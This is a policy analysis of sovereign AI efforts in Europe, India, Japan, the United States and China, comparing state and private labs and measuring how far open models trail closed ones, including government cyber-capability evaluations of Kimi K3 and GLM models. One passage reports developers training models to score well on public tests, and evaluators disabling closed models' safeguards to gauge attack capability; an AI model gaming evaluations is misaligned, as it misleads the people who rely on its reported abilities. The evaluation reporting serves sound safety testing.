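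**The European Union.** In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Each would have ten times as many chips as Korea's frontier project, but many companies and researchers would share them. The EU spends far less on models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies developing open models for European languages, started with a budget of €37.4 million, while a leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

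Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private lab. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post on the blog consensusdrift, counts six government-backed models in the CNAS index that build on Mistral's, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. The Polish project, from February 2025, is the most recent of the six, but Morocco has since made an agreement with Mistral to develop models for Morocco's languages.

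**India.** The IndiaAI Mission began in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it for chips that Indian developers can rent cheaply. Sarvam AI got access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s. In February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch. It compared the larger one, which has 105 billion parameters, mostly with open models of similar size.

**Japan.** The government has subsidised computing for Japanese developers since 2024. Some of the country's best-known models, such as the Swallow series, adapt Meta's Llama to Japanese. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company that would build a trillion-parameter model, with SoftBank and the startup Preferred Networks involved. That is about $1.3 billion a year, well under half of what Korea has set aside for its frontier project in 2027.

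If the Korean ministry's ranking is right, every model from these countries was behind Motif's in August 2026. This fits Stanford FSI's view that a wide gap remains between governments' ambitions for sovereign AI and what they can operate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a few countries still have most of the advanced models and large-scale computing.

Brookings (2026) judges that almost no country could control every part of AI, from minerals and electricity to chips, models and staff. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out what it depends on, finds more than one supplier and makes sure it can switch between them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes partial sovereignty. This is less ambitious than building a national champion, but a country could achieve much of it with contracts and technical standards.

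### How the United States uses its private labs

The United States could afford a rival to the private labs but has chosen to work through them. Its largest AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, gives researchers access to companies' models and computers. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to the programme's consortium in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

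The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, so they cost the companies less than their face value. A supplier with a 50 percent profit margin spends about $100 million to provide $200 million of computing, and it also gets scientists used to its products. Even so, the pledges are about eight times the $293 million that the Energy Department offered research teams in one of the programme's main funding rounds. Large teams had to include a company to apply. The Genesis Mission therefore strengthens the private labs' position in science, and it does not require the government to train a better model than theirs.

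The US government can also stop a lab from selling its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts. Anthropic was selling leading models again by the end of the year.

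A month later the White House was reportedly deciding who could use the newest models before their general release. Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that both companies' user lists now needed government approval. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

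The American government also wants to help the labs sell abroad. In November the administration planned to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. The plan would bundle American chips and models into packages for foreign buyers who might otherwise choose Chinese ones. An existing export programme, which had received 78 applications by July, offers chosen packages diplomatic support, federal financing and faster export licences.

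The proposed public stakes in the labs would add a financial interest to this influence. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $48 billion, nearly 14 times the public money in Korea's frontier project.

### Whether a state that can command a lab needs to beat it

If the US government can use the best private models before anyone else and decide who else gets them, it already has much of what a national project would provide. A government laboratory would start behind and spend years catching up. Even if it succeeded, it would add only what officials can't get from the labs by contract or by law.

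A government can more easily stop a company from selling a model than make it build one to order. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government could take its business to another lab, but it could not simply order Anthropic's engineers to do the work. The government's powers also fall short of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a government project, under which officials decide when training starts and stops.

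Officials also need to know what they are controlling. NASA kept its own engineers so that it could judge its contractors, and a government can do something similar in AI without training a frontier model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, a week after its release in July 2026. Testing a lab's unreleased models is harder, because the government has to know that they exist and get access to them.

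Using these powers can also damage the labs' business abroad. The June directive gave every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier, only months before Washington planned to promote the same companies as national champions. Suppose a foreign ministry gains $100 million a year by using an American frontier model instead of an open one, but would lose $300 million if its access suddenly ended. If *q* is the chance of losing access in a given year, the American model is worth buying only if

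(1 − *q*) · 100 > *q* · 300

or if *q* is below 25 percent. If the ministry keeps an open model installed and tested, so that a sudden cut-off would cost only $50 million, the American model is worth buying as long as *q* is below about 67 percent. A good fallback can therefore make it more reasonable to rely on a foreign lab. It also gives the ministry a smaller reason to pay for a national model that would replace the lab entirely.

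Most governments have no leading AI lab under their control, so they have to bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a backup and pool their efforts with neighbours. Korea has more bargaining power than most countries because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-speed memory that advanced AI chips need. Promising memory in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models might protect Korea better than 10,000 chips would, although Washington could still break that guarantee.

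## State support and private labs in China

Companies developed China's AI models, largely with private money, although people who believe that a patient state can overtake private labs often cite the country as an example. Those models are now the main foreign competition for American ones. The government has financed the chip industry since 2014 and has had a national plan for AI since 2017, but it paid mostly for things that every developer needs, such as chips, data centres and trained engineers.

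### What the state has paid for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas of AI by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, describes a "new national system" in which the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds competitions and research programmes, and sets standards for testing models. The government did not give the job of developing AI to one national laboratory. Provinces and cities offer their own incentives. These include computing vouchers, subsidies for models and policies to attract skilled workers, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). A voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84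 million) of vouchers in 2025.

Much larger sums have gone through national investment funds. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives the following amounts.

| Fund | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) |
| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |
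| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) |

The chip fund, known as the Big Fund, bought stakes in companies such as SMIC, which manufactures chips for other firms, and the memory maker YMTC. The five amounts total about $120 billion, for investment over many years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about six times that on capital projects in 2026 alone. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, which is more than the amount of any state fund in the table.

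These five funds are only part of the total. By the end of 2024, China had 2,178 government guidance funds, which invest public money in line with official priorities and try to attract private money alongside it. They had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan, or $1.1 trillion, and nearly a quarter of the capital they invested from 2000 to 2023 went to AI-related companies. These figures don't show how much the state has spent on AI models, because some of the commitments are for ordinary infrastructure, not all of the money has been paid in, and "AI-related" covers far more than language models.

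The state also makes electricity cheaper. In late 2025 several inland provinces reportedly cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Such a discount can make up for inefficient hardware. If a Chinese chip needs 40 percent more electricity than an American one to do the same work, halving its price of power makes its electricity bill 30 percent lower than the American chip's at full price (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7).

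The Chinese state also supports demand. Its methods include rules that require public bodies to buy certain technologies, according to the policy journal American Affairs. In August 2025 the State Council set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Many local governments had installed DeepSeek's models early that year, but the company had already become famous without their business.

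*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a shift from direct spending towards mandates, which move the cost of industrial policy from the public budget to companies and banks. The full RAND study adds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. These figures combine all of China's priority industries, so spending on AI may have risen even though the total did not.

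### How patient the money is

On paper, China's guidance funds can wait 15 to 20 years for a return. But Wang, who spent several weeks interviewing investors and startup employees in China, found that companies often have to show results within three to five years.

State funding comes with more short-term demands as it passes from the national to the local level. The 2025 venture fund, for example, finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds that private investors usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want measurable progress before their next review. They also often require a company to bring some of the money back to the local economy, which can distract the company from its long-term work.

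Private fund managers also set time limits. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable too. If an investor puts in 100 million yuan at 8 percent interest and the company misses a five-year deadline, it owes 147 million yuan, probably when it can't easily raise more money.

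These clauses let investors stop funding failing projects, which the soft budget constraint makes difficult for a state. But they also penalize slow projects that would eventually have succeeded, which are the main reason to want patient capital. DiPippo and colleagues also found corruption, short-termism and geographic restrictions in the local funds.

Government policy towards private technology companies has also been unsteady. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership has moved between encouraging growth and tightening control. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) at the start of a campaign that reached most of the large internet companies. Earlier financial rules had cut off much of the private money for startups, and tension with the United States drove foreign investors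 away. By 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned capital provided 82 percent of new money for venture funds. The state's share was therefore large partly because so much other funding had disappeared.

Steady official enthusiasm also produced a lot of waste. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called this a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power.

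### The state institutes and the companies

China also has public laboratories that tried to build leading models themselves, which allows a comparison with private developers in the same country.

| Organisation | Founded | Main backing | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Science ministry and city of Beijing | Wu Dao 2.0 (2021) |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2018 | Governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen | PanGu-α, with Huawei (2021) |
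| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | City of Shanghai | InternLM (2023), Intern-S1 (2025) |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Its own revenue | Qwen series (since 2023) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 2019 | Private and state investors, then a stock listing | GLM-5.2 (2026) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Its founder's hedge fund, then outside investors | R1 (2025), V4 (2026) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Venture investors and Alibaba | Kimi K3 (2026) |

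The institutes started well. In June 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstated Wu Dao's advantage because it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them.

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei had announced PanGu-α two months earlier. Its largest version had 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 15 percent of GPT-3's training compute. Training such a model on Huawei's own chips was still an achievement in 2021. But a funder who judged these projects by parameter count would have thought China was further ahead than it was.

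Companies have since taken over. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives four examples of Chinese models large or capable enough to meet the government's proposed export thresholds, all from companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public laboratory, built the language part of Intern-S1, a model for scientific work, on Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, which saved it the cost of training a large model itself.

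The institutes still do work that helps many developers at once and that a single company has little reason to pay for. BAAI publishes open software and smaller models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory runs widely used model tests. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Peng Cheng Laboratory leads a project to pool scarce computing power for training models.

### What the comparison says about state laboratories

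Part of the apparent success of China's private laboratories began in a public institute, so it does not by itself show that public laboratories are worse at building models. People and methods moved between the two groups. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before founding Moonshot. In 2021 researchers from Tsinghua and BAAI published GLM, a way of training a model by hiding stretches of text and having it fill them in. Zhipu still uses the name for its models.

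Zhipu is also hard to classify. It came out of a state university and has taken money from city-owned investors as well as from Alibaba and Tencent. In March 2025, it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including a company owned by the city of Hangzhou. Its success is evidence for state investment as much as for private enterprise.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose three institutes and 127 companies each had a 3 percent chance of developing a leading model. On average, about four companies would succeed, but there would be a 91 percent chance (0.97³) that no institute did, even though the two groups were equally capable. The institutes had a head start, however, so 3 percent may be too low for them. If each had a 30 percent chance, the chance of all three failing would be only 34 percent. The institutes' failure to develop a leading model is therefore weak evidence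 against state laboratories.

The institutes also had other duties and, as far as outsiders know, never had as much computing power as the largest companies. Most of all, they seem to have lacked a reason to keep going after the first big model. Alibaba and Moonshot lose customers if their models fall behind, while BAAI could return to research without losing any. A state laboratory with a larger budget might do better, but money alone would not create the same commercial pressure.

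### How DeepSeek and Moonshot raised their money

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, so it had no state shareholder when it developed R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025.

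DeepSeek's first outside round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued the company at about 400 billion yuan. Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), although people had expected the state's chip fund to lead the round. The other investors' 30 billion yuan bought about 7.5 percent of the company, which left Liang free to pursue AGI. He told them that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent.

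State investors had bought shares in DeepSeek by October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion, and China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among its backers. The two rounds together raised about $23 billion, more than twice the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The state may help pay for DeepSeek's future models, but it invested after others had taken the greatest risk.

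Moonshot relied on venture investors from the start. Alibaba put in about $800 million in early 2024 for roughly 36 percent of the company. Moonshot was worth $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, and by June it was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026). After releasing Kimi K3 in July, it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, though it had first sought only $1 billion to $2 billion (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026); the title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars). By August it had reportedly opened another round at a valuation of $50 billion, ahead of a planned stock listing in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

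These are small amounts by American standards. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round that year, almost 19 times as much as Moonshot did in July. But private investors have tolerated large losses in China as well. *Meet the American techies who don't care* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan ($107 million). Yet in June its shares were worth $95 billion, almost 900 times its 2025 revenue.

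### How far chip shortages held them back

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. It also restricts the machines that make such chips, which limits what SMIC can produce for Huawei and other Chinese designers. More than a decade after it began, the Big Fund has not yet made up for these restrictions, and Chinese labs still want more advanced chips than they can get. The fund may have built an industry that will supply them later.

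DeepSeek's V3 model, the basis for R1, shows how a lab can work around a shortage. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version for China that calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data was on its way. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters work on each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the final run needed

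6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. If every parameter had worked on every token, it would have needed 18 times as much. DeepSeek put the cost of this run at $5.6 million, which covered only the chip time and left out earlier experiments, staff and the chips themselves.

The Lowy Institute suggests that American restrictions may have sped up this search for efficiency. That is plausible, but the restrictions may not have left DeepSeek better off, because it published its methods and labs with more chips can use them too.

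A compute shortage sets a lab back only slightly unless it gets worse each year. With Epoch AI's newest growth rates and its best guess for algorithmic progress, halving a follower's training compute adds only about two months to its lag (ln 2 / 3.95 years). This helps explain how Chinese labs stay within months of American ones with far less compute.

A chip shortage matters more when a lab is serving customers, because a lab with half as many chips can answer only about half as many requests. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions after K3's release because demand had brought it close to its capacity. Yet many data centres in China had been standing half empty. Local governments had probably built some of them in the wrong places or with chips that suited neither training nor serving large numbers of users. State spending on computing may therefore not provide the kind that the country's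 best companies need.

It is also unclear how well the restrictions worked. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. The Trump administration also accused it of using "covert" methods to build K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, but did not say the methods were necessarily illegal. Beijing calls such accusations of copying models groundless. If the accusations are true, K3 is weaker evidence that Chinese industrial policy works, since the policy was meant to make China independent of American technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) judges that the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap.

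### Patient policy or private competition

In October 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry attributed the rapid rise of Chinese AI companies to "long-term commitment to basic research and sustained investment in innovation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was responding to American sanctions, so it had reason to deny that the companies had copied anyone. It didn't specify whose investment it meant.

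The best evidence that state support has helped China's private labs is the training of DeepSeek's researchers. A 2025 study from Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of them had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, too recently to have trained them itself, and they learned their skills at universities that the state had funded for decades. Government investment in electricity also makes it easier to run large data centres.

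Electric cars are a more direct precedent. Wang counts about 500 electric-vehicle ventures that started between 2015 and 2019 with subsidies, tax breaks and easy local licences. About 400 closed after subsidies began to fall in 2020. The survivors had learned to make cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang thinks AI may follow the same path. Competition among Chinese developers has already cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent. In this view, the waste is part of how the policy works, since investors lose money while the industry's products get better and cheaper.

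The other reading is that the companies would have built these models without state support. RAND's *Full Stack* attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology firms, with state support helping. DeepSeek is the strongest evidence for this reading. It had no state shareholder, and it trained V3 on American chips, which the Big Fund did not help supply. Competition also gave the companies a reason to improve quickly that didn't depend on the government.

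Both readings are partly right. Public money helped produce the engineers, the electricity and many of the data centres, and private competition turned these into good models. But the Chinese case does not support the idea that a state can overtake the leading labs by funding its own project for long enough, since China's state institutes fell behind its companies, which remain somewhat behind the American leaders. The comparison with electric cars also fits a cheap, adequate model better than a frontier one, because BYD won mainly by selling good cars at low prices.

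### The draft export controls of October 2026

The Chinese government now treats private labs' technology as a national asset, even where it owns no shares in the labs. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) invited comments until November 15, but with immediate effect it required exporters to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it.

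Under the draft, a large model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the second limit (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The ministries would also ban all exports of some technologies, including agents for defence and models trained on the most sensitive national data.

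Foreign users could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without a licence. But a Chinese lab would need permission to install a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign bank's own computers, for example, as *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) explains. Models that are already published are exempt, and companies that want to publish a new one would get a licence almost automatically.

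The case of Manus probably influenced the rules. Manus, a startup that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. Under the new rules, officials would learn of such a transfer earlier.

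The government seems to want control without damaging the companies' business. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies before drafting the rules (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). In July officials had reportedly discussed much stricter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, including limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Trivium China, a consultancy, thought those talks could change how Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. The October draft is milder, but a government that issues licences automatically can later start reviewing each application. Countries that plan to rely on free Chinese models would then need Beijing's permission for every new generation. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are out of date, so even strict controls would probably only delay foreign access to them.

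## Tests of the gap between the best models and cheaper ones

A government that relies on free open-weight models gets each new capability later than the customers of the leading labs. Estimates of the delay from 2026 range from two to ten months, mainly because testers used different tests. The delay affects some users much more than others. Cheap models already match the best ones at competition mathematics but are well behind in computer security.

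### How many months open models trail

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and counted the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better.

The measured lag of open models depends on what counts as catching up, because the scores are estimates. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026 and scored about 152 and 158 on Epoch's index, but their margins of error overlap. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled data. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

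Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs don't always release their best models. The best models have also improved since May. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The average gap in May was 8 points, so an open model would now need about 166 to be as close as before, which is what Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored in October. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

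The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI put it eight months behind, at about the level of GPT-5. By June the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and similar on security tasks to one from four months earlier.

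### Why the answer depends on the test

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the gap varies between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
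| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Whether a model met South Korea's target of 95 percent of the leaders' performance would depend on which of these tests was used. V4 Pro reaches 100 percent of GPT-5.5's score on the first, 91 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 56 percent on PortBench.

Part of the reason is that an easy test can't show a large gap. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

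1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ)))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 or 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 percent of the time, a difference few users would notice. If V4 Pro solves it 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 40 percent of the time.

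Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the nine public ones, but by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. A government that chose a model by its published scores would probably overestimate how capable it is.

Tests that rely on people's preferences can make the gap look smaller still. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used votes from a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. By that measure, the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 8 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This result is old, and visitors who read two short answers can't see which model would fail halfway through a long job.

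### The security assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at security tasks but far behind the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome on none of the tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20. If the tasks are a fair sample, Kimi K3's true rate of achieving that outcome is probably below 9 percent, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

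The testers also had the models attempt a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest closed models.

If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, these averages would imply success rates of about 96 percent per step for Kimi K3 and 99 percent for the best models. Kimi K3 would then finish about 25 percent of its attempts and the best models about 80 percent. Both finished fewer than that, which suggests that some steps are much harder than others.

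The assessment has several limits:

- The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so ordinary customers would get less help from them.
- Kimi K3's overall security rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way it was hosted restricted which tests the institutes could run.
- The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.
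- Ten attempts per model are too few to measure completion rates precisely.

Open models soon improved. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

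It is unclear whether the gap in cyber capabilities is closing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models released up to June 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, though the institute had fewer networks to test on. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index.

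### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

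Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet a few weeks later, a new model could do twice as many of these projects.

The gap in value to a user can be larger than the gap in scores, because someone has to check the failures too. Suppose each successful project is worth $300 and checking a result costs $30. Over 100 projects, Fable 5.2, with a 41.3 percent success rate, would produce $12,390 of useful work for $3,000 of checking, a gain of $9,390. A model that succeeds 21 percent of the time would gain $3,300, so it would have to be about $61 cheaper per project to be the better choice.

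A lag of a few months makes a large difference on work like this because progress has been fast. If the odds of success grew at a steady rate between October 2025 and November 2026, the best model six months before Fable 5.2 would have completed about 13 percent of projects. This estimate rests on two data points, so it is only a rough guide to what an open model with a six-month lag could do.

Some work is still too hard for any model. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet replace its staff. An office that does similar work might have little use for either the best models or cheaper ones without close supervision.

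### Where cheap models come close

Programming is harder to classify than mathematics. V4 Pro did badly on PortBench in April, but newer open models are much better. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test that uses difficult software projects. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They add that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the excitement about it.

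When a cheaper model can do the task, the savings are often large. UK AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal ability.

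However, the labs' own small models can be almost as cheap as open ones. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar ability score. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A state that only wants a low price could therefore buy a small American model, so the case for an open model would rest more on control than on price.

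An office that can check answers easily could try the cheap model first and send only its failures to the best, more expensive one. On mathematics problems that the cheap model solves 97 percent of the time, the office would use the expensive model for three in 100. On projects that the cheap model completes 21 percent of the time, the office would use the expensive model for 79 in 100, after paying to check all 100 results.

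### Which government and military uses need the best model

Much government office work consists of short tasks that officials can check and that nobody is trying to sabotage. Cheap models should be adequate for most of it. The table pairs some common uses with the most similar tests, though no public test closely resembles a ministry's work.

| Use | Most similar test | Is an adequate model enough? |
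|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters, summarising documents | Short questions | Usually |
| Routine programming with automatic checks | FrontierSWE, SWE-Bench Verified | Often |
| Long projects with little supervision | Remote Labor Index | Rarely, since even the best model fails more than half the time |
| Finding unknown flaws in government software | ExploitBench | No, if attackers have something better |
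| Intelligence analysis and military planning | No close public match | For routine work, probably; against a better-equipped opponent, perhaps not |

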